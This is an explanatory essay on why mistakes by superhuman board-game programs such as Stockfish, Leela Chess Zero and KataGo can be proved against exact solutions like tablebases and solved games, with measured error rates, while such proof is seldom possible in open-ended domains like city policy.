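# Why errors by superhuman AI can be proved in board games and seldom in other domains

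## What it takes to prove that a stronger player is wrong

Computer programs play chess, Go and several other board games far better than any human. The strongest open-source programs include Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go. These programs still make mistakes, some of which can be proved. In those cases, anyone can verify that a particular move turned a won game into a draw, or a drawn game into a loss. Few other fields allow such proof. People may doubt an AI system's advice on a merger or a tax reform, but they seldom have the means to prove it wrong.

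The first difficulty is finding someone qualified to judge the stronger player's moves. In *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) asked how a tester could fault a suggested move if the program plays better than any potential tester. Strong human players cannot fill this role because they rely on the programs for reliable assessments, as Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. When AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played top professionals, expert onlookers thought it was making mistakes. According to a commentary from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, the onlookers were wrong about those moves, but AlphaGo did make other mistakes, which the professionals could not detect.

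Onlookers can still judge the outcome of a stronger player's game. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on AI, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could play as well as it did, yet its programmers could foresee that it would steer towards a win. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the same distinction to evaluation, noting that people can easily see who won a game but cannot say which of the winner's moves were correct.

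### Game value and provable error

Chess has two players, no dice and no hidden cards, and every game ends in a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In such a game, each position has a *game value*, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. The value of a final position is the result of the game. The value of any earlier position is the best value, for the player to move, among the positions that player can reach in one move. Game theorists call working backwards from the end in this way backward induction, and they call the resulting value the minimax value.

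In symbols, let V(P) be the value of position P for the player whose turn it is: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A legal move m leads to a new position P·m, where the opponent is to move, so its worth to the first player is −V(P·m). Then

V(P) = the largest value of −V(P·m) over all legal moves m,

and m is a *provable error* if −V(P·m) is smaller than V(P). Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, adopt this definition: the player had a forced win before the move and no longer has it, or had a forced draw and no longer has that.

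Under this definition, the rules never force a player to err, because at least one legal move always preserves the position's value. No move in a lost position is an error, because the value cannot fall further, so a player can lose a long game through a single error at move twelve. Two moves that both keep the draw count as equal, even if only one sets the opponent a difficult problem. Anderson and colleagues mention softer definitions that would credit the trickier move, but this one has the advantage of not depending on guesses about the opponent.

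Every chess position has a true value, but for most positions nobody can compute it. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) notes that backward induction works for every position in principle, but that the game is too large for it in practice. The exceptions are positions covered by an *exact solver*, a table or algorithm that gives each one's true value. For chess endings with few pieces, the solver is a *tablebase*, a table of all such positions that programmers fill in by working backwards from finished games.

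### What an engine's number means

An *engine* chooses moves by combining search with evaluation: it tries out sequences of moves and scores the positions they lead to. Stockfish reports its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Leela Chess Zero and KataGo follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. In these engines, a *policy network* proposes promising moves, and a *value network* estimates the result from a given position. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, using the outputs of both networks to choose which branches to explore.

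An engine's *search budget* is how far it looks ahead. Programmers measure it in plies of depth (a ply is one player's turn), nodes (positions the search examines), or visits (the number of times the search passes through a position). An engine usually plays better with a larger budget, so a report that "Stockfish erred" means little unless the reader knows the budget.

The true value of a position is a win, a draw or a loss. A centipawn score, such as an advantage of 0.66 pawns, is not a game value, and neither is an estimated winning chance. An engine may rate one move well above another when both lead to the same result under best play, so Anderson and colleagues decline to call the lower-rated move an error. *Ground truth* means the correct answer, independent of the system under judgement, and an engine's evaluation does not qualify. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in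 large language models using chess* (2026), which grades the chess of language models against engines, treats engine scores as a robust heuristic but states that they are not ground truth, since chess remains unsolved.

### Superhuman on average, right in each position

The word "superhuman" describes results over many games, usually measured by Elo rating. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is about 0.91.

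But the figure is an average over the positions the two players happen to reach. The stronger player may still go wrong every time in some class of positions, called a *blind spot*, if those positions seldom arise or opponents do not know how to exploit them. A rating is also relative to a pool of players, so it does not measure how far all of them fall short of perfect play. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of chess engines programmed by AI agents, warns that 1800 points from a ladder of engines are not the same as 1800 points from human tournaments.

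Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when AlphaZero-type programs play against themselves, White wins some games and Black wins others. Under perfect play, every game from the same starting position would have the same result, whether a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. The programs therefore fall short of perfect play, though the results alone don't show which moves were errors.

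### Wrong answers and missed options

Some of a system's errors are *wrong answers*, such as a false statement or a proof with a gap. Others are *missed options*, where a better move, proof or plan existed and the system did not find it. A critic can often expose a wrong answer by examining the answer itself. To expose a missed option, the critic has to supply the better option or at least show that one exists.

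In chess, making a bad move and overlooking a better one are the same error. The player must choose exactly one move from a short, complete list, so a move worsens the game value precisely when the list contained a better one. An exact solver covers the whole list, so it identifies both the bad move and the better one that the player overlooked. In other domains, someone can overlook a better option without doing anything demonstrably wrong. A mathematician who reports that she found no proof has said nothing false, even if a proof exists. A company that earns a decent profit from its second-best plan has no obvious failure to explain. No list contains the better plan, and if the planner is the best one available, perhaps nobody else will ever think of it.

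An engine can misjudge a position and still choose the right move. It may put the winning chance at 40% when the position is a forced win, yet play the winning move, because choosing a move only requires ranking the options correctly. Evidence against an engine's evaluations is therefore weaker than evidence against its moves, and it matters which of the two a study has examined.

### The oracle problem

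Software engineers met this difficulty in ordinary programs. Running a program on an input tests it only if one can tell whether the output is correct. The means of telling is called a *test oracle*, a term that goes back to work by William Howden in 1978, and the *oracle problem* is how to test a program without one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour and may give no verdict in some cases. It describes ground truth as an ideal oracle that covers every case and is always right, but that nobody can know except in the most trivial cases.

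A real oracle can fall short of the ideal by accepting wrong behaviour or by rejecting right behaviour. Barr and colleagues call an oracle "sound" if everything it accepts is correct, while Fluri and colleagues call a check "sound" if every violation it finds is a real error, which is close to the opposite. To avoid confusion, this section uses "false alarm" for the rejection of right behaviour and *sensitivity* for the share of real errors that a check catches. A check with no false alarms can still have a very low sensitivity.

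*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* sets out three levels of checking for a chess engine. First, a programmer can have the engine count all legal sequences of moves to a fixed depth (20 after one ply from the starting position, 400 after two) and compare the totals with published figures. Second, the programmer can verify mechanically that a whole game contains only legal moves. Both checks are exact, but they test only whether the engine follows the rules. The third level, the Elo rating, measures the quality of play, but it depends on the pool of players. With these ordinary oracles, a programmer can be quite sure that an engine plays legally, but not that it plays any given position well.

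Tests of AI systems in general use similar methods. In a post with the same title as their paper, *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, Fluri and his co-authors list human answers, formal checks such as those for proofs and code, and relative ratings. They doubt that these will work for superhuman systems. Instead, they propose *consistency checks*, which test whether several answers from one system can all be true together, rather than judging each answer alone. For example, if White and Black swap places on the board and everything else stays equivalent, the player to move has the same chances as before, so an engine that reports very different chances for the two positions must be wrong about at least one. The check does not show which estimate is wrong or what the correct one would be.

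### Five properties that make errors demonstrable

Games offer more than consistency checks because they combine fixed rules, a complete description of the position, an agreed result, the ability to reset the position at will, and a reference stronger than the player. Suppose, by contrast, that a city council must decide whether to charge drivers for entering the city centre. An AI system with an excellent record advises the council to go ahead, and a critic believes the advice is wrong.

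Because the rules of chess are fixed, a critic of a move can list every alternative and the exact position that follows from each. A critic of the charge can't do this, because the council could combine prices, hours, exemptions and new bus routes in any number of ways, and no fixed rules determine how drivers, shopkeepers or courts will respond. The council may also amend the scheme after a year, and then it is no longer clear which decision the critic should judge.

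A chess position can be written in one line of text using a notation called FEN, which records the pieces, the side to move and details such as castling rights. (A small exception is that draws by repetition also depend on earlier positions.) Two people with the same line are looking at the same problem, so neither can defend a mistake by appealing to information the other lacks. Any description of a city, by contrast, leaves things out, and a dispute over an AI's decision about the city will turn to those omissions. A critic might object that the system overlooked night-shift workers, and its defenders might reply that it considered facts the critic never saw.

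Proving an error also requires a result that both sides accept. Chess players accept checkmate. But suppose that after the charge traffic falls, the air improves, some small shops close and commuters from poorer suburbs bear most of the cost. People will disagree about whether this is a success. A policy with a single measurable aim can fail by its own standard, as when a council wants only less traffic and gets more. For such policies, *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) goes too far when it says that policies on social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". But most policies have several aims and belong to what we can call an *open-ended domain*, a field with no agreed procedure for deciding whether an answer is correct. Without an agreed result, a critic cannot say what it would mean for a decision to have made things worse.

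Anyone can set up a chess position again and try the other move as many times as they like. Barr and colleagues use the term "reliable reset" for an operation that returns a program to its starting state. Such a reset lets a critic compare two moves from the same starting point and check whether an error recurs or was a matter of chance. A council cannot return to the morning before the charge. It can compare its traffic with another city's or with its own from the year before, but other things will differ too.

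The opening puzzle seems to rule out the last property. A *reference* is whatever the critic uses to judge a move, and it must be better than the player, since a worse one does harm. *Zugwise* (2026), which describes a program that reads handwritten chess scoresheets, gives a small example. In one game the program correctly read a queen move that an expert had transcribed wrongly. If its developers had treated the transcript as ground truth, they would have counted the correct reading as an error and might have tuned the program to repeat the expert's mistake. Using the council's other advisers as the reference carries the same risk. We assume their record is no better than the system's, so when they disagree with it, they are more likely to be mistaken.

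In chess, a reference does not have to be a stronger player. Because the rules are fixed, the positions complete and the results agreed, a long calculation can establish whether an ending is won, drawn or lost without any talent for chess. It may also yield a *certificate*, a record that anyone can check step by step. A forced mate, for example, is a line of play with an answer to every possible defence. A club player who could never have found the mate can still follow it to the end, and so prove a superhuman engine wrong. The critic of the charge has nothing from which to build such a record.

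Much the same properties make a task easy for AI to learn. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His conditions include an objective truth that everyone agrees on and checks that are fast and can be run in large numbers. They don't include a reference better than the player, and training can work without one. AlphaZero received only the rules of the game and learned from the results of its games against itself. Largely the same properties therefore let AI become superhuman at board games early and let people catch its errors there. If a system became superhuman at city planning in some other way, such as by learning from what people have written, we would have no reason to expect to also have the means to catch its errors.

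## How an exact solution proves an error

Programmers fill a chess tablebase by *retrograde analysis*, which starts from the positions whose result the rules already fix and works backwards from them.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Take the ending of king and rook against king. A program solves it in five steps:

1. List every legal arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
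2. Find the checkmates and mark them as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position marked as lost, because the opponent then has to play from there.
4. Mark a position as lost if the player has legal moves and all of them lead to positions marked as won.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a full pass marks nothing new, then mark everything left over as a draw.

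The remaining positions are draws because the player to move either is in stalemate or has no winning move but can always reach another drawn position. For example, if Black's king can take the rook, taking it leaves only the two kings, which is a draw.

*Compressed Game Solving* (2024) expresses the procedure in terms of sets. Let Wᵢ and Lᵢ be the positions that the player to move wins or loses within i plies, with W₀ and L₀ as the finished games. Then

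Wᵢ₊₁ = W₀ ∪ {positions with a move into Lᵢ}

Lᵢ₊₁ = L₀ ∪ {unfinished positions from which every move leads into Wᵢ}.

The round in which a position first enters one of these sets is its distance from mate in plies.

The finished table gives the value V(P) of every position, again 1, 0 or −1 for the player to move. The size of the error in a move m is the value before the move minus the value after it, both for the player who makes it:

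V(P) − (−V(P·m)) = V(P) + V(P·m).

The size of a move's error is 0 if the move is sound, 1 if it turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and 2 if it turns a win into a loss. Anyone with the table of solved positions can prove an error by looking up the positions before and after the move. At least one legal move is always sound, so a position with n legal moves contains at most n − 1 errors. In the human games that Anderson and colleagues studied, positions with exactly one possible error and positions with exactly one sound move were both common.

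### Every error in one position of Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In 1901, Charles Bouton published a rule that gives the value of every position. It uses the *nim-sum*, which is the sum of the heap sizes in binary, added without carrying, so that a column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 if not. With best play, the player to move loses if the nim-sum is 0 and wins otherwise.

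The proof starts from the end of the game, when no counters remain, the nim-sum is 0 and the player to move has lost. If the nim-sum is 0 earlier in the game, any move changes exactly one heap, so at least one column changes and the new nim-sum is not 0. If the nim-sum is some other number s, at least one heap has a 1 in the leftmost column where s has a 1. Flipping that heap's digits wherever s has a 1 gives a smaller number, and reducing the heap to that number brings the nim-sum back to 0. The winning player can do this after every reply until the counters run out.

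Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, and their nim-sum is 010, or 2. Only one of the twelve legal moves leaves a nim-sum of 0.

| Move | Heaps left | Nim-sum | Opponent's winning reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2 | 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 → 1 |
| 3 → 1 | 1, 4, 5 | 0 | none |
| 3 → 0 | 4, 5 | 1 | 5 → 4 |
| 4 → 3 | 3, 3, 5 | 5 | 5 → 0 |
| 4 → 2 | 3, 2, 5 | 4 | 5 → 1 |
| 4 → 1 | 3, 1, 5 | 7 | 5 → 2 |
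| 4 → 0 | 3, 5 | 6 | 5 → 3 |
| 5 → 4 | 3, 4, 4 | 3 | 3 → 0 |
| 5 → 3 | 3, 4, 3 | 4 | 4 → 0 |
| 5 → 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 5 | 4 → 1 |
| 5 → 1 | 3, 4, 1 | 6 | 4 → 2 |
| 5 → 0 | 3, 4 | 7 | 4 → 3 |

The other eleven moves are provable errors because each turns a win into a loss. If a player removes the whole heap of 3, for example, the opponent can cut the heap of 5 to 4 and then copy each of the player's moves in the other heap, which guarantees the opponent the last counter. A beginner can win this way against any player, however strong.

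The Sprague–Grundy theorem extends Nim's rule to any finite game in which both players have the same moves and the last to move wins (explained in *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis, 2022). Each position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, whose size is the smallest non-negative whole number that does not appear among the heap sizes of the positions one move away. For some of these games, nobody knows a fast way to compute the heap size on large boards, and AlphaZero-style programs have trouble learning even Nim. Chess has no known formula of this kind, so a solver has to store its positions or search through them.

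### How much of a game a solution covers

Researchers distinguish three levels of solution, which differ in how many errors they can prove. An *ultra-weak* solution gives only the value of the starting position. In Hex, for example, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The game cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow the same strategy as if moving second, because an extra stone never hurts its owner. Both would then win, which is impossible, so the first player has the winning strategy. A first player who loses at Hex has therefore made an error, but this argument does not show which move it was.

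A *weak* solution adds a strategy that achieves the value from the start of the game. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) weakly solved checkers and proved that it is a draw. They used retrograde analysis to find the exact values of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They then only had to search forward from the opening until they reached those positions. Proving that a player can hold the draw requires only one adequate move for that player at each turn, with an answer to every reply, so the search could skip most of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

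The proof that checkers is a draw does not settle whether many moves are errors. After the opening moves 12–16 and 24–19 (the numbers refer to squares), it establishes that 9–13 loses for Black and that each of Black's six other moves achieves at most a draw. So 9–13 is an error if at least one of those six draws, but not if all six lose, because Black was then already lost. The researchers did not need to find out which, because the starting position is a draw in either case.

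In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) reached the same level for Othello, which is also a draw. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which meant searching 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. Much of that work went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead, because a proof cannot rely on an estimate. Takizawa proved that certain early deviations lose. However, the resulting program is only guaranteed not to lose, so it may not take advantage of an opponent's blunder.

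A *strong* solution gives the value of every position that legal play can reach, so it can prove any error. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced a strong solution of Connect Four as an 89.6-gigabyte table, after 47 hours on a single processor core. Of the seven possible first moves, only the centre column wins. The two columns beside it draw and the outer four lose, so the other six moves are provable errors.

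Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari is Solved*, strongly solved awari, an African game of sowing and capturing stones, by working through 889 billion positions. The game is a draw, as people expected, but the solution proved that two replies in the opening thought to lose actually draw, and that some openings thought to draw actually lose. Irving (2014), in *Pentago is a First Player Win*, strongly solved a game with thousands of times more positions, 3.0 × 10¹⁵.

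*Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a type of solution between weak and strong. It covers every position that can arise while at least one player follows a fixed perfect strategy. For Connect Four, a strong solution covers about 9,000 times as many positions. A semi-strong solution can prove every error made against the perfect player, but two fallible players may soon reach positions it doesn't cover.

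### Seven chess pieces, and part of eight

Chess tablebases are strong solutions for endings with few pieces. They are complete up to seven pieces, counting both kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof on the free chess site Lichess, reports that they cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes. Engines such as Stockfish can consult these tables during play.

The eight-piece endings contain about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions, roughly ninety times as many as the seven-piece endings. A capture leads to a seven-piece ending and a promotion to another eight-piece ending, so programmers have to solve those first. For an ending with rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, they must first solve 175 other eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce that number to 8, but some values would be wrong because a player sometimes has to promote to a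 lesser piece.

Lichess's *Op1* describes a partial set by Marc Bourzutschky that avoids most of this work. It covers endings in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote before a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece ending already in the tables. The set contains only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice.

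In May 2026 Ronald de Man, who wrote the original software for the seven-piece tables, presented a program that can in principle generate the remaining eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, posted under the name syzygy, he estimated that the 2,520 tables would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes. He did not expect anyone to complete them before 2030.

A full chess game starts with 32 pieces. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰. If each position took about 0.35 bits, as in the seven-piece tables, a table of even 10⁴⁰ positions would need about 10²³ times the storage of the complete eight-piece set.

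A weak solution would need much less. In the checkers and Othello proofs, the number of positions searched was very roughly the number of positions in the game raised to the two-thirds power. Two cases do not establish a rule, but if chess followed the same pattern, the search would cover at least 10²⁶ positions, tens of millions of times as many as for Othello. Takizawa suggests that chess could be the next famous game to be solved, though perhaps only after a theoretical breakthrough.

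Go on the full 19×19 board is much further from being solved, with about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Chess tablebases start from endings with few pieces, but a Go board fills up as the game proceeds, so it has many possible late positions. Because Go has rules against repetition, the value of a position can also depend on how the players reached it.

### Why people trust the tables

One reason to trust a table entry more than an engine's score is that a simple program can check the whole table, even though its trillions of entries are too many for a person to read. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a separate verifier that compared each position's value with the values of the positions one move later.

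This check must include the distance to the win. Suppose a table marks position A as won because it has a move to B, and marks B as lost because its only move leads back to A. The two entries are consistent, but the players would repeat these moves and draw. Including distances reveals the mistake, because if A is a win in 9 plies, B must be a loss in 8, so A must be a win in 7, which contradicts the first entry. If all the wins and losses pass this test, and every drawn position has a move that keeps the draw and none that wins, the whole table is correct.

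A verifier that encodes the rules incorrectly could still approve a wrong table, so agreement between programs written by different people matters too. De Man found that his statistics for one eight-piece ending, four knights against two rooks, matched Bourzutschky's. Böck reproduced earlier counts of Connect Four positions. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes tables for two chess endings that the researchers computed from scratch. They checked their position counts against a separate public computation and their longest mate against a figure from Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis.

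In support of their weak solution of checkers, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that an error in the search forty plies from the start would almost never change the value of the whole game. That is a good reason to believe that checkers is a draw, but it doesn't show that the search has the right value for any single position deep in the game, which a critic needs to prove a particular move wrong.

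### A verdict of 1851 overturned

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz judged that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain defensive position near a corner, and chess authorities believed this for over a century. In 1972 John Roycroft, editor of the chess endings magazine *EG*, showed that the bishops could force the defender out of the corner, but he did not establish whether the defender could set up the same position near another corner.

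Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories settled the question with his chess computer Belle. EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983) reported that the two bishops win from the supposedly safe position and from nearly every other position in the ending. The longest wins take about 66 moves. They include a phase of about 23 moves that Roycroft could not find in any book, some of them very slow and hard to understand. NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a note on a change to Stockfish, says the win from the 1851 position takes 45 moves.

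Before accepting the result, Roycroft asked Thompson for lines of play that listed every equally good alternative, and he worked out the five-phase plan behind them. He wrote that computers in unexplored territory should not be trusted blindly, but he found the demonstration convincing. Until then, no critic could have proved that a player with the bishops who agreed to a draw in that position was giving up a win.

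Larger tables keep revealing such cases. Lichess cites a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi that reached an eight-piece ending and ended in a draw. White was winning in that ending, although the win is hard to find even with an engine, so White must have made at least one provable error.

### What a tablebase does not count as an error

Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In one seven-piece ending, White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture, so the position is a win without the rule and a draw with it. A move that throws away such a win is an error only if the rule doesn't apply, so a claim of error has to state whether it does. The seven-piece tables account for the rule. The partial eight-piece tables measure the distance to mate or to a winning capture or promotion, and Lichess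 warns users where the rule might change the result.

The fifty-move rule also exposes a gap in the definition of error. A player with a winning rook ending could move the rook back and forth for fifty moves, reaching a won position every time. A table that ignores the rule would show no error, yet the game would end in a draw. If the position includes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, the table can show the error, which is the first move after which too few moves remain to force the win.

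Winning slowly is not a provable error, even if the player mates in thirty moves instead of three. A different payoff can make slowness an error, but as Takizawa notes, it also defines a different game, with its own best moves. The awari database counts captured stones, so a move that wins by less than the best available margin is an error there. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, use a Connect Four solver that scores faster wins higher, so a move that misses the top score may still win by force.

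In drawn positions, an exact solution hides another kind of difference between moves, because it treats every move that keeps the draw as equal. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* reports that a program playing only from the strong solution lets its opponents draw surprisingly easily. To give the program a better chance of beating fallible opponents, the researchers ranked the draws by a heuristic estimate of the positions each leads to, but choosing a lower-ranked draw is still not a provable error.

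## Strong programs measured against exact solutions

Once a game is solved, anyone can check the programs that play it for errors. Researchers have done this for awari, chess endings, Go endgame problems, Nim, Connect Four and Chomp, and found errors in every program. However, few of the programs were clearly superhuman in the form tested. Some ran without search or at reduced strength, and others were small academic programs whose strength against people was never measured.

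### Errors that no opponent punished

In 2000 two awari programs, Marvin and Softwari, played eight games at the Computer Olympiad in London. Awari starts with 48 stones. Both programs had complete tables for positions with 34 stones or fewer, so the organisers stopped each game when it reached 34. People expected play before that point to be nearly perfect too. Two years later Romein and Bal checked the games against their solution and found that Marvin had chosen a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%.

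Because awari's solution counts captured stones, some of these errors lost a stone without changing who should win. On average, each program lost about a quarter of a stone per move. Some of the errors were in the programs' prepared openings, as early as the third move. Romein and Bal estimated that either program would lose to their database by about 27 stones to 21.

Marvin won the last game 26–22, and with it the match, despite making thirteen wrong moves. Three times it turned a winning position into a drawn one, and each time Softwari made an error within its next two moves. These mistakes cannot be inferred from the score.

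Expert commentators in 2000 had caught some of the errors in the match but missed others. They wrote that after a bad sixth move in the last game, Softwari remained at least two stones behind, although it drew level three times. They also criticised a correct move by Marvin and recommended one that loses a stone. Romein and Bal describe the two programs as world-champion-level but report no games against people, so the match is evidence about the best programs of the time, which were not necessarily superhuman.

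A program that plays against itself can also fail to exploit its own errors. Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Connect Four and graded 60 complete games of self-play with a perfect solver. Of the 2,165 moves, 1,700 (78.5%) were among the solver's best. Every game had at least one mismatch, and on average the first came within the opening two moves. Because this solver ranks faster wins higher, some of the other 465 moves may have delayed a win without losing it.

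Another of their counts does not have this weakness. In 814 positions, the player to move would lose if both sides played perfectly, but in 117 of them (14%) that player went on to win. This can only happen if the opponent later makes a provable error, although several of the 117 positions may come before the same error.

Such games can also mislead the program in training. It learns from the results of its own games, so a lost position that ends in a win becomes an example of a good position. Kong and colleagues suspect this is one reason the programs fall short of perfect play, but their experiments do not isolate this effect. They describe their work as comparing superhuman and perfect play, but did not test their programs against people.

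### Error rates over every position

In chess endings with few pieces, researchers can test a program on every position, not just those reached in a set of games. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero this way on nine endings with three or four pieces, using every position in which the choice of move affects the result. Leela made one move in each position, and the researchers used a tablebase to count its provable errors.

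They compared a strong network with an early one that had received only 60 updates since starting from random play. Each network played first without search, choosing the move that its policy network rated highest, and then with a search of 400 simulations per move. (Each simulation follows one line of play through the search tree.) Haque (2021), in a master's thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, gives the number of mistakes for larger searches too. The results for the strong network in the four-piece endings were as follows, leaving out the kings:

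| Ending | Positions | Mistakes, no search | Mistakes, 400 simulations | Mistakes, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

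Over all six endings, the strong network erred about once in 430 positions without search, once in 29,000 with 400 simulations and once in 230,000 with 1,600. Without search, the early network erred in about 10% of positions. Even with 1,600 simulations, it made about 80,000 mistakes, more than the strong network made without search.

The thesis also covers a sample of 830,716 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The strong network erred in 1.86% of them without search, 0.086% with 400 simulations and 0.028% with 1,600. These rates are many times higher than in the four-piece endings, but Haque chose this ending partly for its difficulty, so the extra piece may not account for the whole increase.

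Because every position was graded, the researchers could also look for patterns in the mistakes. They sorted won positions by the length of the available mate, and drawn positions by the length of the longest mate that a wrong move would allow. Without search, the network erred most often at lengths that few positions share, even when the mate was short. Such positions may also have been rare in training, but the researchers did not count how often they appeared there. In the queen against rook ending, a search of 400 simulations removed all the mistakes at short lengths but left some at longer ones.

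Search occasionally turned a correct choice into a mistake. In one position with queen and rook against queen, White is in check and has five legal moves, two of which win. The policy network's first choice was a winning move, and the search kept it for the first 36 simulations. From then until about 80,000 simulations, the search chose moves that only draw. Leela's search averages the value network's estimates over the positions it examines after each move. As simulations accumulate, this average outweighs the policy network's initial preference. If the value network overrates the positions after a drawing move, a longer search therefore steers Leela toward that move until the search reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

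Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the networks of the two engines without search. (Stockfish's network only scores positions and does not propose moves.) They tested won and drawn positions separately, using all positions in the endings with three and four pieces and a 1% sample of those with five. Stockfish's network erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela's in 1.32% and 1.07%. These averages conceal large differences between endings:

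| Ending | Result with best play | Stockfish network's error rate | Leela network's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v bishop | Win | 0.11% | 0.38% |
| Queen v rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Rook v rook | Win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Rook v pawn | Win | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Rook v pawn | Draw | 4.12% | 3.14% |
| Queen and rook v pawn | Win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Queen and rook v pawn | Draw | 0.54% | 3.44% |
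| Bishop and knight v pawn | Win | 4.34% | 3.36% |
| Bishop and knight v pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |

The researchers then tested both engines with a 400-node search on four of the sets where their results had differed most: drawn positions with queen against rook, won and drawn positions with rook against pawn, and won positions with rook against rook. Both engines made far fewer mistakes, and Leela remained ahead.

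Stockfish's network seems to have a small blind spot in won positions with queen and rook against a lone pawn. Human players seldom miss a chance to capture the pawn, but error rates calculated from Sadmine and colleagues' counts show that the network erred about five times as often when the pawn was under attack as when it was safe (0.39% against 0.08%). In six of the seven other endings they examined, it erred less often when the pawn was under attack. The network's low overall error rate in the queen and rook ending would not have revealed this.

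These chess results are weak evidence of how the engines play at full strength. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to an Elo rating of 2850, the highest setting they found in Stockfish at the time. According to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of cheating in chess, Stockfish at reduced strength randomly favours slightly weaker moves, so the handicap may have caused some of its mistakes. Leela's error rate also depends heavily on which network it uses. Without search, the version Sadmine and colleagues tested erred about thirty times as often with rook against rook as the strong network that Haque and colleagues used.

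Leela's network alone is not superhuman. Zhou and Riis say only that it occasionally beats strong human players. With 400 to 1,600 simulations it plays much better, but neither study tested it against people at that setting. In competition, an engine with access to tablebases would avoid these mistakes by looking up the right move. The results matter more for positions that no tablebase covers, where the engine has to rely on the same networks and search.

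### Won positions that the program rated as lost

Go has an exact solver for endgames in which walls of safe stones divide the unsettled part of the board into small, independent areas. The solver solves each area separately and then combines the results to find the best move on the whole board. It can handle endgames whose solutions run to more than 60 moves.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used this solver to grade KataGo. They started with 22 problems from *Mathematical Go* by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White is to move and can win by half a point. They also adapted the problems so that the solver could separate the areas, and played out some of the adapted problems perfectly to collect 126 more positions.

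KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the original problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits. On the 126 further positions, it found one in 94% and 98%. Many of those positions are easier because they have between four and ten winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two. A smaller, weaker network solved 40% of the original problems without search and only about 60% with 102,400 visits. The strong network did not solve all the original problems either, and its results declined at some of the larger visit counts.

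KataGo then played against the solver from won positions, using the strong network and 500 visits per move. It won 90.8% of games from the positions collected through perfect play, and every game from an easier set made from parts of a single problem. A program that finds a winning move 98% of the time can still lose a noticeable share of won games, because it has several chances to go wrong in each game and the solver exploits the first mistake.

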